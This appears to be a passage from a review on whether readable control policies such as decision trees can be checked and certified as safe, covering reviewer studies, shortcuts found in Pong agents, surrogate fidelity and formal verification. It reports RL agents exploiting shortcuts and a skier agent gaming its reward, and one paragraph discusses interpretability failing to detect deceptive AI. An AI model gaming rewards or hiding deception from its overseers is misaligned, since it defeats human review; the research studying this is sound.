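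Greenman and colleagues gave students and researchers the simpler task of judging whether a run satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, which is related to the notation used in the capture-the-flag study. They did much better than the capture-the-flag participants, but they had only one run to check and two answers to choose from. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a similar weakness. In one round, people were reliably right about runs that satisfied the formula, but they were not right significantly more often than wrong about runs that broke it.

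Being trained in a notation is also different from being trained to find faults. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that formal-methods experts rarely check specifications by hand, and suggest that auditors or quality-assurance staff might be better at it because their job is to look for broken rules. Participants also had little at stake. They received $5, another 67 cents for each correct answer, and a $25 bonus if they had the most correct answers. A certifier who would have to answer for an accident has a stronger reason to keep looking after finding one plan that works. These are good reasons not to treat 45 percent as an estimate of professional certifiers' accuracy, but certifiers may still have the bias, which also appeared among trained readers of Z.

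### When a visible formula hides a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they look at one case with the model's formula beside it. The four experiments involved 3,800 people recruited on an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight.

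The two-feature formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. That works for ordinary apartments, but neither formula accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to its predicted price, and anyone who reads the formula and looks at the apartment can see why that is wrong.

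In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the prediction. Their advantage over the other groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, converted from the reported test statistics. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were on average.

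For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the second experiment, which repeated the test with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to match typical American prices, the difference was about 0.34 standard deviations. These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if transparency helped people spot errors. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, a milder oddity, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, though people who saw a formula still made larger errors about the actual price.

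Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen or written down pulls their next estimate towards it. People who understood the formula had correctly guessed that the model's price would be high, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. The other is information overload, in which people who are busy with coefficients may not notice that the apartment is strange.

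In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before hearing about any model, and could then revise their estimates. People who saw the formula corrected the mistake as well as people who didn't see it. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step where participants guessed the model's output. Half of the participants saw a red message that said the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't on two odd apartments, by about 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations. With the message, the difference was no longer significant, and people overall moved further away from the inflated prices.

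Anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the harm remained after the researchers removed the guessing step. Overload is a better explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw the fullest display, which showed all eight coefficients, also did worst at guessing the prediction, following it and estimating the price. The evidence for overload is still indirect, because the message both directed people's attention to the odd layout and told them what to do about it.

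This experiment resembles control less than capture the flag does. Its participants were laypeople pricing apartments one at a time, whereas a reviewer approves a policy once and the policy then makes thousands of decisions without supervision. Decision trees may also be less distracting than columns of coefficients. But seeing the whole rule did not help participants notice that it failed, and safety reviewers have to catch the same kind of fault, a simple rule that works in ordinary cases and fails badly in an unusual one.

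### Watching the policy instead

Showing people what a policy does might help if they miss faults in its written rules. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if a change to a policy is an improvement. Their 280 participants watched an agent on a grid collect coloured balls, avoid lava and head for a goal, and then marked the actions they would have chosen differently. After each of five rounds, a program selected a new policy from a pre-trained set based on which agreed best with the corrections so far. Participants then decided whether to keep the old policy or accept the new one, except in a control group that received the new one automatically.

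Before choosing between the two policies, one group watched both on the board they had just corrected, another on the board where the policies' scores differed most, and a third on a random board. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards.

People who watched the familiar board rejected only 42.0 percent of the updates that failed to improve the policy, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. People who watched the board with the greatest difference rejected 72.7 percent. The two groups did about equally well on updates that helped.

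The people who watched the familiar board were better than the other group at recognising updates that helped on that board (89.8 percent correct against 77.7 percent), but they wrongly assumed that an improvement there would carry over to other boards. They were also about as satisfied with their demonstrations as the group that saw the more revealing ones, so asking reviewers whether an explanation was helpful would not have exposed the problem.

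Solomon and colleagues needed a simulator and a known scoring rule to find the revealing board. A safety reviewer would need both too, and would have to rely on the scoring rule to capture the danger. Choosing the better of two policies is also easier than declaring one of them safe, because the better policy may still steer the agent into lava.

### How much an approval is worth

These figures allow a rough calculation of how far a person's approval should change anyone's mind. By Bayes' rule,

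odds that an approved update is good = odds before review × P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad).

In the control group of Solomon and colleagues, 65 percent of the updates improved the average score. Suppose reviewers accept 90 percent of good updates. If they also accept 58 percent of bad ones, as the familiar-board group did, an accepted update has a 74 percent chance of being good, only nine percentage points higher than without review. If they accept 27.3 percent of bad ones, as the other group did, the chance is 86 percent.

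The share of dangerous policies that reviewers approve matters most, and a single accuracy figure can hide it. If 95 of every 100 policies are safe, a certifier who approves everything is right 95 percent of the time but misses all five dangerous ones. A bias towards approval is therefore hard to notice in an organisation that mostly receives good designs. To measure it, the organisation would have to plant known faults in the policies under review and count how many its reviewers find.

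Some of the remedies have experimental support. Warning people about unusual cases worked for apartment prices, and showing demonstrations chosen for contrast worked on the grid. The third apartment experiment also suggests that reviewers should write down what they expect before they see the model, though other details of the experiment changed at the same time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

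Siu and colleagues propose several aids for reviewers that they have not tested. Reviewers could pick the valid set of rules from several, so they couldn't simply say yes. They could see example runs next to the rules, or have the rules rewritten in an equivalent form that is easier to reason about. They could also train as auditors do. The results on the grid suggest that example runs need careful selection, since a run from a familiar situation can make a reviewer more confident in a bad policy.

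None of these experiments tested qualified safety engineers reviewing a learned controller for a real machine, with the time, tools and accountability of an actual review. The participants were students, researchers and laypeople, so we don't know how often such engineers would miss a fault. The experiments do show that people can miss a danger in a model they can read, so anyone who relies on expert reading as evidence of safety should measure how well the experts spot faults.

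The apartment study itself contains one good example of expert reading. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments on which their model would fail, and they found them by reading its coefficients. The model gave far too much weight to extra bathrooms, which they note would have been harder to discover in a black box. They knew the model well and, like the people who repaired the LEAPS programs, were looking for faults, whereas their participants were only trying to estimate prices.

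## What does reading a policy catch, and is the policy read the one that acts?

People who knew a model well and looked for faults have found some that test scores did not reveal. The best-documented case in a control policy comes from the video game Pong.

### Faults that readers have found

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose each action in three stages. An extractor first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree uses these to pick an action. On Pong, these agents averaged 17.2 points, more than the human reference score of 14.6.

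Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's path for one game state and found that it used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then discovered that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. A policy that copies the opponent's height therefore usually ends up where the ball will arrive. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

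To test this reading, they made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary neural networks trained on the same game. Saliency maps of these networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the networks based their moves on sensible features of the game. Reading one policy thus helped the researchers find a fault in networks whose policies nobody could read.

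Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained without that entry could play whether or not the opponent was visible. They averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, nearly the same as the faulty agents.

The fault was easy to see partly because the tree's inputs included the distance between the paddles. Each comparison in such a tree checks one input against a threshold. With only the two heights as inputs, the tree would have needed many comparisons to approximate the same rule, and a reader could easily have missed the pattern.

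*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model was a set of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home might have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because the networks could have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

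In the LEAPS study, by Trivedi and colleagues, people repaired short programs for a robot on a grid. The study is weaker evidence for the value of reading a policy than it appears from its headline figures, which are averages over only three people. These people had programming experience but did not know the robot's language, and they had 30 minutes per program. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the maximum.

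| Task | Original program | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add markers to marked squares | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Place a marker in each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Most of the 97.1 percent average improvement after three edits came from the corner task, where the reward tripled. The original program for that task turns the robot right more than twenty times in a row and then places a single marker. Four right turns return the robot to its original direction, so anyone who reads the program can see that most of it does nothing. Participants could also run each version, watch the robot and see the new reward. The study therefore shows that people can debug such programs by both reading and testing them, but not how much they would have found by reading alone.

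### What these faults have in common

In all three cases, the fault was visible in one place. The Pong tree used the wrong object, the pneumonia model had a rule that contradicted medical knowledge, and the corner program spent most of its length turning on the spot. A reader who knew what should matter in the task could recognise the problem without working through a whole run. The inputs and commands also had meaningful names, unlike the numbered features of the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

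Reading is much less likely to catch a harmful sequence of actions that each look sensible. Branicky's tree is an extreme example, since both of its control laws are stable and the danger comes from the order in which the tree applies them. Delfosse and colleagues found a simpler example in a skiing game, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags. They added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. A rule that steers towards the gap looks right because the skier has to go there, and the problem only appears when the skier arrives and stops. They corrected it by adding a reward for speed.

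Even a fault in a single rule may look harmless to a reader who does not know how conditions could change. Following the opponent's paddle works well in ordinary Pong and became a serious fault only when the opponent disappeared. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for such weaknesses by changing the games. They made one change to each of 15 Atari games, usually to make it easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. People who had practised only the original games did better on 13 of the 15 changed versions.

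The decision-tree agents lost less than 30 percent of their performance on nine of the 15 games and more on the other six. Overall, they coped better than most of the neural networks, which counts in favour of readable policies, or at least of policies that work with objects and their relations. But the trees still had weaknesses that the researchers found by changing the games rather than by reading the trees.

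### A tree that outlived its teacher

In the cases so far, people either read the policy that acted or used what they read to form a hypothesis, which they then tested on the other policies. The third premise is harder to defend when a decision tree stands in for a neural network, as in a recent study of power grids.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) uses a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 transmission lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. The controller prevents overloads by choosing from 219 actions that change how the grid is connected. Each substation has busbars, the conductors where lines, generators and loads meet, and moving a line from one busbar to another changes the path that power takes. A line's loading is its flow divided by its thermal limit, and the line is overloaded when this value exceeds 1. The simulator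 may disconnect a line that stays overloaded.

A neural network first learned a policy by reinforcement learning. A decision tree was then fitted to records of the network's actions in stressed states, where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree has a depth of 18 and 100 leaves. A random forest, also fitted for comparison, combines the votes of 100 larger trees and has 190,628 nodes in total, far too many to read.

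The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3 percent of the test states. All the controllers then ran the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks (6,048 five-minute steps).

| Controller | Agreement with the network's top action | Average steps survived | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
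| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree lasted longer than its teacher network even though it chose a different action in more than a fifth of the test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons. The network was not fully trained and still chose its actions partly at random, so it sometimes picked a poor one, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree also learned only from stressed states, so it used none of its 100 leaves on quiet periods, when little needs doing.

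The forest matched the network much less often than the tree did, yet it completed as many episodes and lasted almost exactly as many steps. So fidelity predicted very little about how these controllers performed.

The tree also relied on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input and records how much the policy's choices worsen. The network depended mostly on line loadings, most of all that of line 11, while the tree depended mostly on how the grid was connected, most of all on the busbar of one element. The measure is less reliable when inputs are correlated, as they are likely to be in a grid. Still, reading the tree would probably give the wrong explanation of why the network acts as it does.

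The tree's rules are based mainly on how the grid is connected, which might make them easier for an engineer to check, since operators also think about switching that way. But Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may fail when the loads change and the connections stay the same.

In one of the three episodes with plotted line loadings, the tree survived all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this episode counts as a success. If safety meant that no line ever exceeds its limit, the episode would count as a failure, and the survival figures do not show how many of the other 58 completed episodes would too. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate controller, "not a safety-certified system", and say it would need separate guardrails.

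### How small disagreements add up

Suppose an operator keeps a neural network in control and uses a tree to explain it. What a reviewer learns about a run from the tree applies to the network only while the two choose the same actions. If the fidelity is q and disagreements at different steps are independent, the probability that they agree at all n steps is qⁿ. At 99.9 percent fidelity, the probability is about 82 percent for 200 steps. The table gives the probability for other cases, including the 6,048 steps of a grid episode.

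| Fidelity per step | 10 steps | 200 steps | 6,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 13.4% | practically 0 |
| 78.3% | 8.7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

To have a 95 percent chance of matching the network at every step of a grid episode, the tree could differ from it at only about one step in 118,000.

A single disagreement between the tree and the network can affect many later steps, because it may send the network into states the tree would never have reached. At 99.9 percent fidelity, a run of 200 steps contains 0.2 disagreements on average, but about 19 of the steps (9 percent) come at or after the first disagreement. In a run of 6,048 steps, 84 percent do. A proof that the tree avoids some unsafe state would give little assurance about the network in that part of the run.

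These figures assume that disagreements are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Successive states resemble each other, so disagreements tend to cluster. At the same overall fidelity, clustering means that more runs have no disagreements and the remaining runs have more of them. Fidelity may also be lower in use than in testing. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested their tree on stressed states recorded while the network was in control, but a tree in control will reach other states.

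Fidelity also doesn't measure harm. A disagreement counts the same whether the two actions are equally good or one of them causes an accident. Looser measures are easily confused with fidelity. The grid tree's action was among the network's three highest-ranked actions in 99.9 percent of test states, but that figure counts the network's second choice as a match, even though it may be much worse than the first.

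None of this matters if the tree itself is in control. The network then only supplies training data, and disagreeing with it is not in itself good or bad. The grid tree did better than its teacher. In the toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a starting position from which the tree loses and its neural teacher does not. In both cases, the safety claim has to be about the tree, and reviewers have to check the tree's own runs.

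Putting the tree in control therefore removes the problem of fidelity, but it may reduce performance. Ringer and Tokic compared ten neural networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. On most of the simpler tasks, the tree scored about as well as the network. On two simulated walking and running tasks, it did much worse, averaging 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on one and 1,815 against 3,917 on the other. An operator has the strongest reason to keep the network in control on tasks like these, so an explanation of the network would be most useful here. But with such a large gap in scores, the tree explains the network poorly.

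Pruning a tree creates the same problem, because the pruned tree is a new policy. One of Ringer and Tokic's pruning methods removes the least-used branches first, and it relies on their check of the average reward because some rarely used branches turned out to be crucial. But the test runs may never use a branch that handles an emergency, and removing it would then leave the average unchanged. Anyone who reads the pruned tree should therefore make sure that it is the one that runs, and should not assume that tests of the original still apply.

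### Holding a network to a readable plan

A third option, besides replacing the network or only describing it, is to make the network follow what people have read. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for cases where a person approves a plan, such as a response to a cyberattack, before a system carries it out.

The method simulates the network many times from the current state. At each step, it groups the simulated runs by the action the network takes, up to a maximum number of groups. This produces a tree of possible future actions, with each branch marked by how likely the network is to follow it. This tree, unlike a decision tree, reads as a plan. For example, the network might take one action first and then one of two others, depending on what happens.

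When the system runs, the network still chooses the actions, but only from those the tree lists for that step, so the sequence of actions must follow a branch that the person has read. When the run reaches the end of a branch, the program builds a new tree from the current state.

This makes the third premise true for the list of allowed actions, which an ordinary surrogate can't do. It doesn't guarantee the outcomes of those actions, because the tree comes from a limited number of simulated runs and depends on the simulator. If something happens that never occurred in the simulations, the right response may not be on the list, and the network then couldn't choose it. A reviewer would also have to read a new tree each time the old one runs out, which is practical for a plan with a few large decisions but not for a controller that acts many times a second.

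### The part of the policy that nobody reads

A readable policy needs readable inputs, and on a real machine another component has to produce them. One condition in the LEAPS language checks whether the square in front of the robot is clear. In the grid world, the simulator always gives the correct result. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would need another way to check, such as object-detection networks or proximity sensors. The program "if the front is clear, move" would still be easy to read, but whether the robot hits someone would depend on a detector that the reader may not be able to inspect.

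The Pong agents had a similar advantage. Delfosse and colleagues used an extractor that takes the objects' positions from the game's memory rather than from the picture, and they call it nearly perfect. This also helps to explain why Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes had very little effect on agents that work with objects. Changing a ball's colour does not affect the position a program reads from memory, but it might cause a camera-based detector to misplace the ball.

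Delfosse and colleagues tested how much extractor errors would matter. They made the extractor miss objects with 5 percent probability and added random errors to each position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except one, in which a kangaroo climbs between platforms to reach her young. This is encouraging, but these agents used small neural networks in place of the decision trees, so the result does not show that the readable versions would work equally well with such errors.

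Random errors of this kind are also relatively easy to handle. The Pong paddle is 16 pixels high. If the heights of the ball and the paddle each have an independent error of 3 pixels, the measured distance between them is off by more than 8 pixels, half the paddle's height, in about 6 percent of frames. An error in one frame matters little if the next frame corrects it. A real detector may instead repeat the same mistake for as long as its cause lasts, for example by missing a person in dark clothing for a whole street crossing. The tree would then apply its rules correctly to a false description of the scene, and reading the rules would not reveal the error.

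A reviewer who reads only the final stage has therefore read only part of the policy. The safety claim also has to cover the extractor, and evidence about the extractor's errors has to come from testing it in the conditions where the machine will work.

### Partial explanations of neural networks

Reading a tree reveals little about the network it imitates, but reading the network itself is also difficult. In Pong, saliency maps correctly showed that the ball and both paddles influenced the network's choice, but not that the network was using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. Blüml and colleagues conclude that for such networks, only changing the environment can demonstrate reliance on a shortcut.

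More recent methods try to describe the steps of a network's computation, though most of this work is on language models rather than controllers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a language model with a more readable substitute, then traced which of the substitute's components led to a given output. The substitute produced the same output as the original model in about half of the cases. To explain a single output, they added correction terms for the substitute's errors, which made the match exact but were themselves unexplained. They also tested their explanations by changing a component inside the original model and checking whether the output changed as predicted. Such a test can give good evidence that a component plays the role they describe, but it cannot show that the description includes everything that matters.

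Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, draws a similar conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that current methods leave part of a network's computation unexplained, and that researchers cannot tell whether that part is important. Finding signs of deception is useful, but finding none does not rule it out, because it may be in the unexplained part. He still recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several, because it may catch problems that behavioural tests miss.

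## When can a readable policy be proved safe, and what does the proof leave out?

A decision tree spells out the whole policy. Its comparisons divide the possible states into regions, and the policy takes one action in each. Given a model of the machine, a computer can use these regions to work out what happens from every permitted starting state at once, instead of simulating them one by one.

### How the check works

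The computer keeps track of the reachable set, which contains all the states that the closed loop can get to from the permitted starts. The simplest way to store this set is as boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable. At each time step, the computer

1. splits every box at the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies within a single leaf;
2. applies that leaf's action and the law of motion to the piece, which gives a new box;
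3. checks whether any new box overlaps the unsafe states;
4. starts again from the new boxes if none does.

Suppose a robot moves along a line. Let x be its position in metres from a mark on the floor and v its velocity in metres per step. In each step,

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t).

The tree contains one comparison. It sets u to 0.2 if x is below 0 and to −0.2 otherwise, so it always pushes the robot towards the mark. A run may start with x between −0.1 and 0.3 and a velocity between 0 and 0.1. The robot must stay within 0.5 metres of the mark.

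The threshold at 0 splits the starting box in two. In the left piece, positions run from −0.1 to 0 and the tree pushes right. Adding the lowest velocity to the lowest position and the highest velocity to the highest position gives new positions from −0.1 to 0.1, and the push raises the velocities to between 0.2 and 0.3. This new box also spans the threshold, so the computer has to split it again in the second step.

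| Time | Pushes so far | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
| After step 1 | right | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| After step 1 | left | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to −0.1 |
| After step 2 | right, right | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| After step 2 | right, left | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| After step 2 | left, left | −0.2 to 0.3 | −0.4 to −0.3 |

No box extends further than 0.4 metres from the mark, which proves that the robot stays within its limit for two steps from all of the infinitely many permitted starts. In the third step, the box that went right twice moves to positions between 0.5 and 0.8, which overlap the unsafe states. A robot that starts at −0.1 with a velocity of 0.05 does reach an unsafe state, moving to −0.05, then to 0.2, then to 0.65. It overshoots because the tree ignores velocity.

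Some overlaps are false alarms, because a box does not record how the variables depend on each other. After the first step, the upper box in the table contains position −0.1 with velocity 0.3. To reach that velocity, the robot must have started with velocity 0.1, and at that starting velocity it could only reach −0.1 from −0.2, which is not a permitted starting position. If the unsafe states included this combination, the computer would raise a false alarm. A verdict of "safe" is still a proof, because the boxes always contain every state that can occur, but a verdict of "unsafe" needs a concrete run to confirm it.

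A computer can also write the whole run as one large formula and search for a starting state that leads to an unsafe one. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the two approaches. The formula needs a copy of the policy for every time step, so it soon becomes hard to solve. Working through a few steps at a time is often more practical, but the errors in the sets build up.

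### A perfect score and a missed ball

Bastani and colleagues took the single-formula approach in their 2018 paper introducing VIPER. For their toy version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, counting comparisons and leaves. The tree kept the ball in play for the full 250 time steps in all 50 test games.

They then gave the game's physics, the tree and the requirement to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Z3 searched for a permitted starting state from which the ball would not return to the top of the screen in time.

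Z3 found the losing start mentioned earlier. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this run and found a region of states in which the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region. Their other repair was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each repair, they ran the solver again and proved that the policy never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

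Reading and proof worked well together here. The solver found a failing start that had not come up in 50 perfect games, and people could see from the tree what was going wrong. The solver then confirmed that the repair worked for all balls that start in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of 1 to 2 units per step, the only starts the claim covered.

The proof for cart-pole was much narrower. A decision tree with a single comparison kept the pole up for all 200 steps in tests, but the proof covered only ten steps of the linear model. Z3 completed it in 1.5 seconds.

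Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree was stable, meaning that it would bring the cart and pole back to rest at the centre. The tree had a perfect score, but neither it nor the neural network it imitated was stable, because the score only required that the pole not fall. To get a stable one, they had to train another tree to imitate a conventional controller, calculated from the equations of motion, instead of the network.

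The proof for the new tree uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. A system with such a function must settle at the resting point. The proof covers every starting state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero, again for an approximation of the physics.

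### Cart-pole trees over 200 steps

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used boxes to check much longer runs. They required the cart to stay within 2.4 units and the pole within 12 degrees, the usual limits, for 200 steps. They chose six trees that had averaged at least 490 points out of 500 in tests. Three came from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly, without a neural teacher.

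All six trees passed the check for ten steps, the horizon Bastani and colleagues had used. None passed for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof reached only step 27. An unproved tree may still be safe, since the verifier can raise a false alarm or run out of memory. But König and colleagues found real failures for two of the six. One failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would probably miss the failures.

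The failures barely affected the average score because nearly all starts were harmless, not because of the scoring rule. In cart-pole, a policy earns a point for every step until it breaks the requirement, so the score covers exactly what the safety claim covers.

König and colleagues also checked all 21 trees they had made with VIPER. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found concrete failures for 20. Only three of the 21 trees had averaged 490 points or more, which makes this result less alarming. Some of the others were limited to two or four leaves, and a tree with a poor score can be expected to drop the pole. The high-scoring tree with 12 failures matters more for certification, because anyone judging by its score would have accepted it.

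### Training on the failures

When a check fails, VESPA uses the alarms to retrain the existing tree instead of training a new policy from scratch. It works backwards through the recorded actions from each box that reached an unsafe state, ten steps for cart-pole, to find states from which the failure developed. Starting from the unsafe box itself would be useless because the pole has already fallen too far. The tree then trains further, starting half of its practice runs from these earlier states and half from the ordinary starting states. The verifier checks the result, and on cart-pole VESPA keeps the new tree only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

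To find out how much the alarms contributed, König and colleagues ran the same loop with all practice runs starting from ordinary states.

| | Before retraining | With alarms | Without alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: runs proved for all 200 steps | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Cart-pole: average score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
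| Mountain car: runs proved from every start | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

On cart-pole, the alarms mainly saved time. Two rounds of retraining with them achieved about as much as ten without them. The final difference is hard to judge because many of the figures are only lower bounds. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with alarms and in 26 of those without. The 48 runs also came from only 12 policies, because König and colleagues represented each policy as a full tree and a pruned tree that take the same actions, then retrained each tree twice.

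The average score probably fell because the practice runs ended at step 200, where the safety claim also ends, while the score counts 500 steps. Retraining may therefore have produced some trees that hold the pole up for the first 200 steps and drop it later.

In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to swing back and forth to gain speed. The proof must show that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, so it concerns reaching a goal in time rather than avoiding danger. König and colleagues divided the starting positions into 16,384 narrow intervals and checked each one separately. Before retraining, the trees provably reached the goal from 55.7 percent of the intervals on average. After retraining, most trees had a proof for every interval, and the average score rose slightly. Most of this success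 came from repeated training and checking, since the loop without alarms also produced a proof in 46 of 60 runs.

### False alarms and memory

On mountain car, few of the alarms were false. In a coarser check, König and colleagues ran 1,024 simulations from each of the 2,737 intervals that had no proof, and found a run that missed the goal in 98.6 percent of them.

The cart-pole alarms were less reliable. For 18 trees, König and colleagues took the part of the starting set that had led to the first alarm, split it into 16 smaller boxes and checked each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes got past the step at which the original check had failed, so the first alarm had been false. The trees were therefore often safe for longer than the reported number of steps. The alarms still improved training, perhaps because states close to a failure are useful to practise on even if the failure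 cannot happen.

The error in a single step was typically at most 0.02 percent of a box's width. But when this error enlarges a box enough to cross a threshold, the computer has to follow an extra piece with a different action, and that piece may contain no states the system can actually reach. Smaller starting boxes reduce the problem but increase the number of boxes to follow.

VESPA can also store the states as zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with slanted sides. They preserve linear dependence between variables, so VESPA would not raise a false alarm by losing the link between the robot's position and velocity. However, a zonotope cut at one of the tree's thresholds is generally no longer a zonotope, so VESPA has to enclose the piece in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues used zonotopes for mountain car, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other, and boxes for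 cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often.

Memory limited what VESPA could verify on cart-pole. A tree with L leaves can cut each box into up to L pieces at every step. VESPA discards any box that lies inside another with the same action, which loses nothing, but there were still too many boxes to fit in the memory of a high-end graphics processor. This happened with only four state variables and trees at most seven comparisons deep, many of which a patient person could read.

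### Unlimited time and the moments between decisions

Checks at separate time steps also miss what happens in between. A machine could cross a limit after the policy acts and return before it acts again. According to König and colleagues, *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids this by following sets of states through continuous time.

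*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) covers policies that combine many trees, and safety claims that have no time limit. Predicate abstraction sorts states into a finite number of groups, according to which of a list of conditions each state meets. A computer then works out which groups the system can move between. If no chain of moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, no run ever becomes unsafe. The method can also raise false alarms, because a chain may link moves that start from different states in the same group, even if no single run could make those moves in sequence.

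### Checking one decision at a time

Some useful properties concern only what the policy does in a given state, so a computer can check them without tracing how the system changes over time. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) checked such properties for policies that control the heating and cooling of a simulated office building. The policies are decision trees that choose a target temperature every 15 minutes based on the room temperature, the weather and the number of people present. The tree for Pittsburgh has 1,199 nodes, and the one for Tucson has 3,291.

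The safety rule required the target temperature to be above the room temperature whenever the room is too cold, and below it whenever the room is too warm. A program worked out the range of inputs that leads to each leaf and checked the leaf's target against the rule. The Pittsburgh tree passed. In the Tucson tree, 88 of the 1,646 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the program replaced their targets with the middle of the comfort range. Few reviewers would have found all 88 by reading the tree. The same edit would have been much harder in a neural network, where changing one parameter affects decisions in many states.

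This check guarantees that the system always pushes the temperature in the right direction, but not that the room stays comfortable. An and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement targets could overshoot. They only estimated how often a comfortable room would stay comfortable, by sampling typical conditions and predicting the next temperature with a model learned from past data. The estimates were 94.6 percent for Pittsburgh and 95.1 percent for Tucson.

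They argue that checking one step ahead is enough for any horizon, because every run that fails contains a step that fails. That would be correct if every step passed, but if about 5 percent of steps fail, a larger share of long runs will fail. With an independent 5 percent chance of failure at each step, only 36 percent of runs would stay in the comfort range for 20 steps, or five hours.

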